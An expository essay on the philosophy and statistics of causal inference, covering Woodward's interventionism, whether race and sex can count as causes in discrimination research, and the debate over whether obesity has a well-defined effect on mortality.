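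All of this depends on having the right equations, and data on the variables may not be enough to choose them. Woodward gives an algebraic example, which looks like this with invented numbers and three measured variables A, B and C:

B = 2A + U

C = A + 3B + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = 7A + W, where W = 3U + V. Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the values of A, B and C unchanged, so no observation of the undisturbed system could favour one pair of equations over the other. But the two pairs imply different effects of interventions. If something from outside raises B by one, C rises by three under the original pair and does not change under the new pair, because B no longer appears in the equation for C.

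Woodward sees two drawbacks in Pearl's account of intervention. Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave intact the mechanism connecting X to Y, which is awkward if we want to use interventions to explain what it means for X to cause Y. Pearl also calls the whole distribution of Y under do(X = x) the causal effect of X, which includes the influence of Y's other causes. Woodward prefers to define a causal effect as the difference between outcomes under two interventions, much as Rubin did.

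### Setting a value and making a change

Pearl's algebra lets an analyst replace any equation in a model. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, uses an example in which sex affects a job applicant's experience, and both affect the employer's score for the applicant. Being a man adds α to experience and β directly to the score, and each point of experience adds one point to the score. Replacing the equation for sex with the value "man" rather than "woman" therefore changes the score by α + β.

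A second analyst in De Lara's example uses potential outcomes and assumes ignorability, which here means that sex is independent of the potential scores among applicants with the same experience. This analyst gets only β. If α is 3 and β is 2, the first analyst gets 5, the total effect, and the second gets 2, the direct effect, which leaves out the part that goes through experience. Woodward (2007) draws a similar distinction, calling X a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. De Lara's example shows that the two notations do not always describe the same comparison, and that an analyst can calculate an "effect of sex" without saying how anyone's sex could have been different.

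Woodward calls this kind of operation a setting intervention. The analyst gives a variable a new value and works out what follows, without having to ask whether anything could bring the change about. The alternative, which Woodward calls a possibility-constrained notion of intervention, requires the intervention to be possible in some sense.

Whether the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black counts as causal depends on which of the two notions of intervention we use. An analyst could define a variable "animal" with the values raven, kitten and lizard, write an equation that makes colour depend on it, and set the variable to "raven". Under the notion of setting interventions, being a raven is then a cause of blackness. But a change in a variable normally means that the same thing has first one value and then another, or at least could have had either. We have no coherent idea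 of what it would mean for a raven to become a lizard, so under the other notion no intervention is possible and the claim is not causal.

Some people find it obvious that being a raven causes blackness and will take this as a reason to prefer setting interventions. Others find the claim unclear and would replace it with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment, since we know what it would mean to change those. Woodward thinks Holland and Rubin would also prefer this replacement. It has the practical advantage of identifying what a biologist should investigate.

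For a change to be "possible" here, Woodward requires only a coherent description of it and a well-grounded theory from which we can work out what would follow. He thinks that Newton's theory provides both for the Moon's effect on the tides. Requiring the change to be physically possible would exclude too much. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* is a push that acts at a single instant. Probably no real push is like that, but physicists have sound mathematics for calculating its effect.

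In the same notes, Woodward reports a problem that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock found with using setting interventions alone. An equation relating two quantities can usually be solved for either one. If intervening only means choosing a number and calculating the rest, we could choose a height for the tides, calculate the Moon's pull, and conclude that the tides cause the pull. Requiring interventions to be possible avoids this result, because no possible intervention on the tides would change the Moon's pull in this way.

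Quantum physics provides another case, in which a conservation law can relate the spins of two entangled particles, but intervening on one particle cannot control the spin of the other. With setting interventions, the relation looks causal because a law connects the two values. Most physicists deny that it is causal, and the possibility constraint implies the same. These cases give good reasons to prefer some constraint, though Woodward admits it is hard to say precisely what "possible" should mean.

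### Cartwright's charge of operationalism

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that accounts like Woodward's are operationalist. Operationalists tie the meaning of a concept to one procedure for testing it, and hold that the concept does not apply where nobody can carry out the procedure. She complained that interventionists overlook other ways of finding out about causes and refuse to speak of causes "just because our test cannot be applied".

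Woodward replied that he does not require anyone to be able to carry out the intervention. On his account, a causal claim has a truth value whenever there is a fact about what *would* happen under the intervention. He also accepts that purely observational data can support such a claim, which he still interprets as a claim about what would happen under an intervention.

This answers the charge as Cartwright stated it. Under a possibility constraint, some cases, such as the raven, still cannot be called causal, but that is because nobody can say what the change would be, not because a test is unavailable. The charge is a fairer criticism of Holland, who excluded scholastic achievement only because he could not picture the experiment.

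Cartwright also objected that Woodward uses a single criterion for causation, whereas she thinks several matter and their importance varies from case to case. Woodward agrees that he uses one criterion, but replies that this would be a fault only if another criterion clearly gave a better answer in some realistic cases, and that Cartwright has not produced an uncontroversial one. The neglected plant is a possible candidate, but most people would blame the gardener.

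### What remains of the motto

Woodward's version of Holland's motto does not require an experimenter. He asks whether any process, human or natural, could change the supposed cause in the right way, and he accepts some changes that would break the laws of nature. Studying for an exam troubled Holland but is not a problem for Woodward, because a student could let a coin toss decide how much she studies, and that could be an intervention.

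Woodward keeps the comparison of potential outcomes at the centre of Holland's model. If he also requires interventions to be possible, he keeps the condition that the same unit could have had either value. Holland's argument against attributes then still applies to any property that a unit could not have lacked, such as being a raven, but one has to show separately for each property that the unit could not have lacked it. An analyst who uses only setting interventions also gives up the condition that the unit could have had either value, and can treat any variable in a model as a cause.

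Woodward also keeps the requirement that people say which change they mean. A causal claim may be unclear because we cannot describe any change that fits it, or because many changes fit it and would have different results, as Miguel Hernán has argued about obesity. Holland reduced a claim about an attribute to an association, whereas Woodward would look for a clearer claim about something that could change, such as an employer's belief about an applicant's sex.

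## Can race and sex be causes?

United States law forbids employers to reject someone "because of" race or sex. *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner, 2007) notes that this wording seems to call for a causal inquiry. The Supreme Court read it that way in a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, using the test "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) discuss the ruling in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Medical researchers ask a similar question when they study whether being a woman makes a patient more likely to return to hospital after heart surgery.

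In Holland's model, race and sex are attributes, and attributes have no causal effects. This makes them a hard case for the motto, because courts and researchers ask about the effects of both. If Holland was right, those effects do not exist, unless courts and researchers mean something else by "race" and "sex". Several writers have tried to say what else they might mean, while others think Holland was wrong.

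### Race without an effect of its own

Holland (2003) kept to his position in *Causation and Race*. Researchers who predict an outcome such as income from race and other variables often report the coefficient for race as a "race effect", and Holland thought it was a mistake to interpret it causally. Marcellesi quotes him as saying that, since he was White, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

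Holland did give race a role in causal studies, in helping to explain why a treatment affects some people more than others. He illustrated this with tests designed to change the distribution of Black and White test takers' scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new test raises Black test takers' scores by 20 points on average and White test takers' scores by 5. As in Kellermann's comparison of men and women applying for a job, both figures are causal effects, but the difference between them, which statisticians call an interaction, is not one.

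Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway's well-known study of traffic stops fits this scheme, although they did not present it as an application of Holland's ideas. They compared the racial disparity in police stops during the day with the disparity at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day is evidence that officers use race to decide whom to stop. The treatment is daylight, so the comparison does not require imagining the same driver as a member of another race.

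Holland's proposal is less useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know whether this employer would have hired her if she had not been Black. The employer could see her race throughout, and she needs a comparison in which something about race is different.

### Race as the employer perceives it

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, found such a comparison by applying the treatment to the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The unit is an employer considering an application, and the treatment is the employer's perception that the applicant is Black rather than White. The same employer could have formed a different impression from the same application, so both potential outcomes exist.

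Defining the treatment as perceived race also gives it a starting time. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggested that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. An applicant already has her education by then, so an analyst can compare applicants with the same education. If the treatment were being Black, it would have begun at birth and might have affected her schooling. Comparing only equally educated people would then remove part of the effect the analyst was trying to measure, an error statisticians call post-treatment bias.

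Choosing a starting time also means deciding which earlier influences the decision-maker is not responsible for. Greiner thought this acceptable in hiring, since the law does not usually blame an employer for earlier discrimination by other people. He was less comfortable with it in the case of a university that spends less on women's teams because its female students are less interested in sport. Stereotypes probably shaped those interests, and we may want the university to counteract them. The analyst then cannot treat the students' interests as given, which leaves fewer covariates to make ignorability plausible.

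Marcellesi objected to replacing race with perceived race as the cause. He asked why we should not then say that perceived work experience, not work experience, affects wages. This is not much of a problem, because an employer who has only a résumé does respond to the experience they infer from it. He also asked whose perception matters when there are many employers. An experiment can average over employers, but the question is harder for education or health, where the relevant perceptions may be those of teachers, landlords and doctors over many years.

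Marcellesi's remaining objection concerns an employer who judges race by skin colour alone. Such an employer will mistreat some people outside the group and spare some who belong to it, so Marcellesi doubted that this was racial discrimination. But an employer who rejects applicants because he believes they are Black is acting on race as he understands it, even if he sometimes gets their race wrong.

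Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, found a more serious gap in Greiner and Rubin's approach. Race may affect hiring by two routes: an employer may react to an applicant's race, and earlier discrimination may have kept the applicant from getting the qualifications she needed. The employer's perception of her race is part of only the first route and cannot explain why she lacks a degree. Greiner and Rubin therefore defined one effect that matters in court, but social scientists also use the word "race" in ways that this effect doesn't cover.

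### Two experiments with names

Researchers can change an employer's perception of race by changing the name on a job application. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a name that sounded Black, such as Lakisha or Jamal, or White, such as Emily or Greg. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so a White name increased callbacks by about 50%. Mossé and colleagues note that a better résumé also increased callbacks more when the name was White.

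Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment in 2022. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. The overall gap was smaller than the 3.2 points in the earlier experiment, but the two studies covered different employers and jobs, so this does not show that discrimination declined.

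Both experiments satisfy Holland's strictest requirements. An experimenter can assign a name, and random assignment gives good reason to attribute the difference in responses to the names. The units are the employers or their job openings, not the applicants, who do not exist.

So the experiments measured the effect of names on employers, not the effect of having lived as a Black or a White person. Someone who attended worse schools because of racial segregation may have a weaker résumé, but the experimenters made the résumés comparable, which removed that disadvantage. They also did not observe interviews, pay negotiations or jobs that people get through friends. A company could therefore treat every résumé fairly and still employ few Black people, and even where companies favour White names, that might not be the main reason for a wage gap.

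### Why a name can stand for race

Whether employers' responses to the names show racial discrimination depends on what employers inferred from the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates to find names that were more common among Black or White babies, then surveyed people to find out which race they associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not identify them as Black names, although both were more common among Black babies.

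Weinberger calls randomly assigning names to job applications a signal manipulation. An ordinary intervention on a name would separate it from everything that normally determines it, including race, so the name would no longer carry any information. In the experiment, names are assigned at random, but the experimenter picks names that an applicant of one race or the other would plausibly have. The employer doesn't know about the experiment and interprets the name as usual.

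Weinberger compares race to a painting's authenticity. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether authenticity raises the price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Buyers respond to the listing because they care whether the painting is authentic. In the same way, he argues, an employer who ignores Lakisha's application is responding to the race that the name indicates.

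Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, described such experiments differently, treating race as a collection of elements, some of which can change. A researcher can expose people to a racial cue, or compare people within one racial group who differ in one of the changeable elements. For example, if a lottery allowed some Black families to move to another neighbourhood, comparing winners with losers would give a causal effect by Holland's standard. But this would be the effect of the neighbourhood on Black families, and could not by itself explain a gap between Black and White families.

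Weinberger objected that calling a name a part of race does not explain why the experimenters chose these names and not others. The bundle also has no rule for what belongs in it. His own account explains the choice of names better, because it specifies what the names have to convey, but it doesn't show that they convey nothing else. Employers may take a name as a sign of social class as well as race, and Weinberger concedes that his method cannot tell the two apart.

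The effect of race or sex is even harder to define in a face-to-face meeting. After the 2016 presidential debates, some academics staged a performance in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't rule out that Clinton's sex counted against her, because people may react differently to the same smile on a man and on a woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but then he may also have needed to change his voice, clothes and jokes, and there is no obvious place to stop. Weinberger concludes that an effect of race or sex has a clear meaning when the list of signals is short, as on a résumé, and loses that meaning as the list becomes open-ended.

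### How much of a gap would close

Health researchers usually want to explain a difference between populations, and an employer's reaction to a name does little to explain one. In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed asking how much of a racial disparity would remain if some other factor, such as childhood income, had the same distribution in both groups.

The following figures for the risk of a disease are invented.

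| Group | Grew up poor | Risk if poor | Risk if not poor | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| White | 30% | 20% | 10% | 13% |

The gap is 8 percentage points. If only 30% of the Black group had grown up poor, and the risks in the table stayed the same, their overall risk would be 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 15% = 18%. The gap would then be 5 points, so equal childhood incomes would have removed 3 of the 8 points.

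The hypothetical change in this calculation is to family income, which a government could raise, not to race. But the result is correct only if poverty itself causes the difference in risk between poor and better-off children of the same race. If poor families also live near polluting factories, and would still live there with more money, raising their incomes would help less than the table implies.

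The 5 points that remain after adjusting for income could come from differences in wealth, neighbourhoods or medical treatment, or from poverty that the income figures do not capture, so they may not be the effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson also considered a more ambitious reading, in which "race" means a combination of skin colour, the parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. They thought this reading required stronger assumptions, since it makes sense only if one can imagine changing all of these.

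### Calling race and sex causes outright

Pearl does not think any of these substitutes is necessary. In his models race and sex can be causes like any others, and he defines discrimination by an employer as the direct effect of race on hiring, the part that does not go through qualifications. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour answered VanderWeele and Robinson in 2014 with a commentary called "Race and Sex Are Causes".

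Marcellesi supported the same conclusion with an imaginary society that has one employer and two racial groups. The workers are alike in education, experience and effort, but the employer pays one group 30% less because he thinks its work is worth less. Most people would explain a worker's low wage by her race together with the employer's belief. But the example does not rule out Greiner and Rubin's explanation, because in a society this simple the employer perceives everyone's race correctly, so race and perceived race always go together.

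In medicine, calling sex a cause can leave open the important question of how it affects the outcome. Xu, Zhu and Coffman (2025), in *Gender Disparities in Rehospitalisations After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, took gender as the treatment and counted how often patients returned to hospital within 60 days of discharge. They found that being a woman increased the number of returns, and that part of the effect went through the pressure in the large veins near the heart during the first day of intensive care.

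Xu and colleagues list several possible reasons why women do worse after this operation: other illnesses, missed diagnoses, undertreatment, delays in treatment and biological differences. A hospital would need to respond differently to each. The study also includes only patients who had the operation. If doctors refer women later than men, the women in the data may have been sicker when they arrived, and some might have had the operation earlier, or not at all, if they had been men. It is then unclear what comparison the total effect of being a woman refers to. The finding about venous pressure is more useful because doctors already measure it and might be able to control it.

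Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, would replace "race causes poverty" with claims about the particular economic and social mechanisms that put one racial group at a disadvantage. Pearl can rightly reply that a claim may be true even if a more specific one would be more useful. But someone who makes the broader claim still has to say which differences in a person's life it covers.

### Whether a social category can vary alone

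Most of these proposals assume that one can change race, or a sign of it, while everything else stays the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this assumption misunderstands race, which she sees as a social category made up partly of the positions people occupy and what others expect of them. If we hold those constant, she argues, little more than skin colour is left to change. She concludes that race cannot be "an isolated treatment" and that discrimination is therefore not the effect of one.

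She illustrated this with an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss that people are deferring to the Royal, not to the cape.

Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu developed the argument in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024). In one of their examples, a prosecutor reads about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. An experimenter could keep the neighbourhood the same and change only the arrestee's race. But the prosecutor would expect to read about a Black man arrested in Brownsville and be surprised to read about a White one, so the word "Brownsville" does not give the prosecutor the same information about the two men.

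The Supreme Court's instruction to change one thing at a time raises a related difficulty. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we change the employee's sex but not the spouse, the employee is a woman married to a man, and the employer would have kept her. If we change the employee's sex but not the sexual orientation, the employee is a woman married to a woman, and the employer would have fired her too. Robin Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman used this case to argue that we have to decide what belongs to the category of sex, and why the law protects it, before choosing a comparison.

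Weinberger accepts much of this but not the conclusion. Giving a commoner a cape and a stick would not explain why Royals have privileges, but it would be a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat Royals differently, if that were in doubt. He also points out that courts need some such comparison to tell whether an employer rejected an applicant because of her race or purely out of personal dislike, which is legal.

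Mossé and colleagues reply by separating two levels of description. They start with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Redness is a cause even though nobody can change the object's colour from red to blue without also changing its particular shade. The bird pecks at every shade of red, so one can ignore the shade when predicting its behaviour.

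They propose that race is related to the social and natural features that constitute it as red is related to crimson. An analyst first states which combinations of features count as being of each race. Race then causes an outcome if changing race, by changing some of those features, changes the outcome. Under this definition, race can be a cause even though it cannot change while its constituents stay the same, just as being red can be a cause even though an object cannot stop being red while it stays crimson.

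This answers the objection that race could never be a cause in a causal model because nobody can isolate it, but it does not tell an analyst which features to include in the list. If the list contains names but not neighbourhoods, a study should vary the name and keep the neighbourhood fixed, and if it contains both, the study should vary them together. Mossé and colleagues accept that people can dispute the list on moral as well as factual grounds, and consider it an advantage that their framework makes the list explicit. The bird is also a convenient example because every shade of red has the same effect, whereas employers may react differently to a Black-sounding name, a Black neighbourhood and a historically Black university. If they do, "the effect of race" is either an average over several different changes or ambiguous between them.

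### Letting other things vary

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that he thinks both sides share, that a causal effect must hold all else equal. His example is an experiment in which Claire Adida and colleagues sent French employers applications from candidates of Senegalese origin, varying only the religion signalled by the résumé. Fewer employers responded positively to the Muslim candidate. But the French debate about discrimination mainly concerns Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither group.

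Leavitt takes as his unit one decision-maker facing one decision, such as a prosecutor reading one arrest file. Let y(1, v) be the decision if the file describes a Black arrestee with other features v, and y(0, v′) the decision if it describes a White arrestee with other features v′. An effect of race on this unit is

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

The potential outcomes model does not require v and v′ to be the same. If they are, the result is the usual all-else-equal effect. Leavitt's alternative is a within-race effect, which assigns features to arrestees of each race in proportion to how common those features are among arrestees of that race. Mixtures are also possible, with some features staying the same and others varying with race.

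Suppose that, at two prosecutors' offices, 60% of Black arrestees and 30% of White arrestees have long criminal records.

| Arrest file | Office A charges | Office B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Black, long record | 80% | 80% |
| White, long record | 70% | 80% |
| Black, short record | 50% | 40% |
| White, short record | 40% | 40% |

In Office A the all-else-equal effect is 10 percentage points, because a Black arrestee is 10 points more likely to face charges than a White arrestee with a similar record. For the within-race effect, we weight the rates by how common each kind of record is among arrestees of that race, which gives 68% for Black arrestees and 49% for White arrestees, a difference of 19 points. An experimenter who paired race and record at random in the files could estimate all four rates and calculate both effects from the same data.

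Office B takes no account of race, so its all-else-equal effect is zero. Its within-race effect is still 12 points (64% against 52%), because it charges people with long records more often and Black arrestees are more likely to have them. Many people would deny that this is discrimination. Others would answer that the police created some of those records by patrolling Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Greiner had the same problem with the university's sports teams. Statistical methods can estimate both effects, but which one measures discrimination depends on what a prosecutor may fairly take into account.

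The choice also matters with real data. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to find out whether Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the within-race effect was positive. Being Hispanic made no detectable difference when the candidates were otherwise alike, but voters favoured a Hispanic candidate who had the traits that usually go with being Hispanic. They might have rewarded some of those traits in any candidate.

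Leavitt's reply to Kohler-Hausmann works only if a person's race is fixed separately from the features that vary. He argues that it is, because people assign race mainly by actual or presumed descent. On this view, a White man arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still White. Someone who thinks neighbourhood and criminal record help determine who counts as White will not accept this. Leavitt also keeps the condition Holland cared about most, because the same prosecutor could have received either file. He does not say what would have happened to the arrestee had his race been different.

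### Finding the part that can change

Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, agree with Holland and look for causes more specific than sex or race. They study exam questions that one group finds harder than another group of equal ability. In the 1980s, the SAT, a US college entrance exam, included a math problem about basketball. About 27% more boys than girls answered it correctly, the largest sex difference on that year's exam.

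Suk and Lyu find it unclear what it would mean to ask how a girl would have answered a question if she had been a boy, so they instead ask how she would have answered if she had had as much exposure to sport as boys typically have. The method comes from James Robins and Thomas Richardson, who divided the treatment "smoking a cigarette" into nicotine and everything else in the cigarette, so that one could imagine changing one without the other. Another of Suk and Lyu's examples is a New York algebra question that students could answer only if they knew how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. The relevant difference between native speakers and students still learning English is whether they know these two words, which a teacher could explain in a minute.

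Dividing sex into components makes the question clearer, but it is still not easy to answer from exam results. Suk and Lyu's model assumes that in the observed data the component always goes with the group, so every boy has a boy's exposure to sport and every girl a girl's. An analyst then cannot separate the effect of exposure to sport from the effects of other differences between boys and girls. The analyst has to assume that no other difference affects their answers, or find girls who play basketball and boys who don't.

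More simply, an exam board could give half the students, chosen at random, the same problem without the basketball story. If the gap between equally able boys and girls were smaller for those students, the story would be responsible for part of the gap. Anyone would count the wording of a question as a treatment, and Holland recommended in 2003 comparing its effects on boys and girls.

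## Does obesity shorten life? Causes that can be changed in several ways

Body weight does not raise the problem of identity that Holland saw in race and sex. A man who loses 15 kilograms is still the same man, so he could have had either weight. But he can lose the weight in many ways, some better for him than others. Under a subtler form of the motto, therefore, a cause must be changeable, and anyone who asks about its effect must also say how it is to change.

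Epidemiologists have debated this mainly in the case of obesity, which they usually measure by body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese.

### Consistency and hidden versions of a treatment

Potential outcomes are useful only if researchers can connect them to the outcomes people actually have. The condition that connects them is called consistency. If X(u) is the treatment that unit u received and Y(u) is the outcome observed, consistency requires that

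if X(u) = x, then Y(u) = Yx(u)

This means that a person's observed outcome is their potential outcome under the treatment they received, however they came to receive it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. After starting, some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner, and some also use formula. A baby whose mother chose to start might therefore have a different weight at three months than if a health programme had persuaded her to.

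Consistency is closely related to Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, which excludes both interference between units, as when one person's vaccination protects another, and hidden versions of a treatment that have different effects. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, illustrate hidden versions with an imaginary trial of cycling for weight loss. The researcher assigns some people to ride 30 miles a week on a local path, unaware that part of it is hilly. Some riders would lose weight only on the hills, where they work harder, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. Each of these people therefore has two possible outcomes with cycling. Assigning people to cycle at random does not solve the problem, because it leaves the version of cycling unspecified.

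The researcher could treat hilly and flat rides as separate treatments. This would make the effects more precise, but each result would apply to fewer cyclists. Separating them would be unnecessary if everyone responded to both kinds of ride in the same way.

### One weight, three risks

Suppose a man with a BMI of 30 has a 10% risk of dying within ten years. The table shows what his risk would be for each of three ways he could reach a BMI of 25. All the figures are invented.

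| How he reaches a BMI of 25 | Ten-year risk of death | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 7% | −3 |
| Diet | 8% | −2 |
| Taking up smoking | 13% | +3 |

The table lists three answers for the effect of a BMI of 25 compared with 30. Consistency fails because "his outcome at 25" could mean more than one quantity.

A researcher could take an average, but the result would depend on how common each method was. Suppose that everyone in a population has the same risks as this man, so there is no confounding. If 50% of those with a BMI of 25 got there by exercise, 30% by diet and 20% by smoking, their average risk is 8.5%, and a BMI of 25 appears to lower the risk by 1.5 points. In a second population, where the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, the average is 10.8%, and the same BMI appears to raise the risk by 0.8 points. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether it is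 healthier to be slimmer, even with no errors in measurement or calculation.

VanderWeele (2018) explains in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* that, under certain assumptions, the estimated effect of a treatment with several versions is an average of the versions' effects, weighted by each version's share among the people who had the treatment. This average is harder to interpret when nobody knows what the versions are or how common each one is. That is a serious limitation for studies of obesity, because a record of someone's BMI does not include how they came to have it.

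### Hernán and Taubman's argument

Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued in *Does obesity shorten life?* that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency because they do not specify which ways of changing BMI they are comparing. Jones (2024) describes the article's central thought experiment in *Paper 1*, a set of notes on the article. Researchers run three randomised trials to find out how to reduce deaths from obesity. The first assigns people to exercise, the second to a diet and the third to both, while each control group carries on as usual. All three programmes lower BMI and mortality, but mortality falls by a different amount in each.

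Each of these trials estimates the effect of a programme, not "the effect of obesity". That is enough for a government that wants to choose the best programme. Someone then analyses records of BMI, habits and deaths in the general population and reports a single figure for the effect of obesity on mortality. This observational study seems to have answered a question that three randomised trials could not.

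Hernán and Taubman thought this was an illusion. An analyst could interpret the single figure as a causal effect by assuming that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely. Alternatively, the figure could be the effect of a complicated intervention that gave obese people the same mixture of diets, habits and other influences on weight as non-obese people, but probably no one could carry that out.

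The vagueness also makes it harder to deal with confounding, because the analyst cannot choose the right covariates without first choosing an intervention. If the question is about losing weight by diet, exercise is a possible confounder, and the analyst should compare people who exercise equally. But if the question is about losing weight by exercise, holding exercise fixed would remove the treatment.

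*Does Water Kill?* (2016), Hernán's later defence of the argument, gives its title as another example of a causal question that is too vague to answer. A glass of clean water a day and a glass from a contaminated well have very different effects on mortality. Hernán advises specifying the intervention until no meaningful vagueness remains, which experts have to judge from what they know at the time. He still maintains on his Harvard web page that the effect of obesity on mortality is not a good scientific question.

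The argument is convincing as a criticism of the single figure. But Hernán and Taubman also drew a much stronger conclusion. *Authors' Reply* (Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2016) quotes them as saying that a causal effect cannot be defined, let alone calculated, unless the intervention is well specified. The example of the three risks does not support this. Smoking harms the man mainly by damaging his lungs and arteries, not by making him thinner. As a way of changing weight, it therefore fails Woodward's condition M2, which excludes anything that affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. So the harm from smoking does not show that weight has no definite effect of its own.

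### Pearl's reply

Pearl's answer in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) centres on defining do(obesity = x) by the smallest change that would set obesity to x while leaving everything else alone, including the way the body responds to obesity. He imagines "Lady Nature" adding a little fat to a certain muscle without changing the person's diet or exercise. Diet and exercise have their own effects, for which an analyst can write separate expressions.

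On this view, the weight loss itself could lower the risk for the man with a BMI of 30 by 2 percentage points, however he achieves it. Exercise would lower it by another point through its other benefits, diet would have no other effect, and smoking would add 5 points through its other harms. The totals would then be 7%, 8% and 13%, as in the table.

Pearl argues that we need this quantity even if we can never produce it by itself. Suppose a salesman offers a drug proven to reduce obesity. If we know that obesity has no effect on anything we care about, we have no reason to buy it. In a comment on an earlier version of the paper, posted on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), he also said that if each unit of obesity took 20 years off a person's life, it would be worth searching for new treatments, even ones with side effects. If it took off a tenth of a year, he said, research on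 weight-loss drugs would be a waste of money.

He also argues that Hernán and Taubman's objection would rule out too many causal claims. Tyre pressure can change only if the volume, temperature or amount of air changes, and each of these has side effects. Yet nobody objects to the claim that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Doctors likewise measure blood pressure and discuss its effects without saying how they would change it.

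Hernán and Taubman have a partial answer, because consistency allows different methods as long as they lead to the same outcome. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, note that several types of drug lower blood pressure by different mechanisms and that, by and large, all have the desired benefits, so blood pressure may come close to meeting this condition. But Pearl could point out that a harmful way of changing a variable doesn't show that the variable's own effect is undefined. Severe bleeding also lowers blood pressure, and nobody concludes from this that high blood pressure has no definite effect on the risk of a stroke.

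Pearl's reply is weaker where it assumes that there is a single thing for Lady Nature to set. For a man 1.80 metres tall, going from a BMI of 30 to 25 means losing about 16 kilograms, which could be fat around the organs, fat under the skin or muscle. Until someone specifies which, no version of do(BMI = 25) leaves "everything else alone". Pearl agrees that BMI is only a rough measure and that obesity should ideally be treated as a list of many factors. But that concedes an important part of the objection, since most of the studies that Hernán and Taubman criticised used BMI.

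Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, separates the problem of indefinite effects from the problem of imperfect interventions. In his example, a trial compares people with high and medium total cholesterol. Total cholesterol has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total could mean a medium amount of both, or a lot of LDL and little HDL. Even a perfect intervention on the total would have no definite effect on heart disease, so researchers should measure the components instead. When the effect is definite and only the available interventions are imperfect, researchers may still be able to estimate the effect indirectly.

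Pearl's reply deals with imperfect interventions, such as smoking to lose weight. But a person can lose either fat or muscle, and that is a problem with BMI itself. Solving it requires a better variable, such as the amount of fat around the organs, and not just a better definition of "do".

Pearl also says that consistency is a theorem, not an assumption. If the man's BMI is already 25, replacing the equation for BMI with "BMI = 25" changes nothing in the model, so his outcome must stay the same. The proof is correct, but it assumes a model in which the outcome depends on BMI in a definite way. If the outcome really depends on where the fat is, and the model leaves that out, the theorem still holds for the model, but we can't use it to work out what would happen to the man. Pearl's approach therefore replaces the assumption Rubin stated openly with the assumption that the model includes the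 right variables.

Even with the right variables, the effect of weight may be hard to find. The table would look the same if weight had no effect and the changes of −3, −2 and +3 came entirely from exercise, diet and smoking. Pearl has shown that the question "how much of this is due to weight?" can have an answer, but three trials of three programmes would not be enough to answer it.

### How much vagueness is acceptable

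VanderWeele takes a position between Pearl's and Hernán's. He calls any specified state of the supposed cause a "hypothetical intervention", whether or not anyone could bring it about. Such an intervention is well defined for a given outcome if the state, the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together determine a single value of each person's outcome, or a single set of probabilities for it.

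By this definition, human action is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cause to be well defined. A change in one gene variant can be well defined even if nobody knows how to make it, because we can easily imagine that variant being different and everything else staying the same. People can take a pill, but if it works better in the morning than in the evening, "taking the pill" is ambiguous. Whether people can change a cause matters more for how useful the answer will be to a policymaker.

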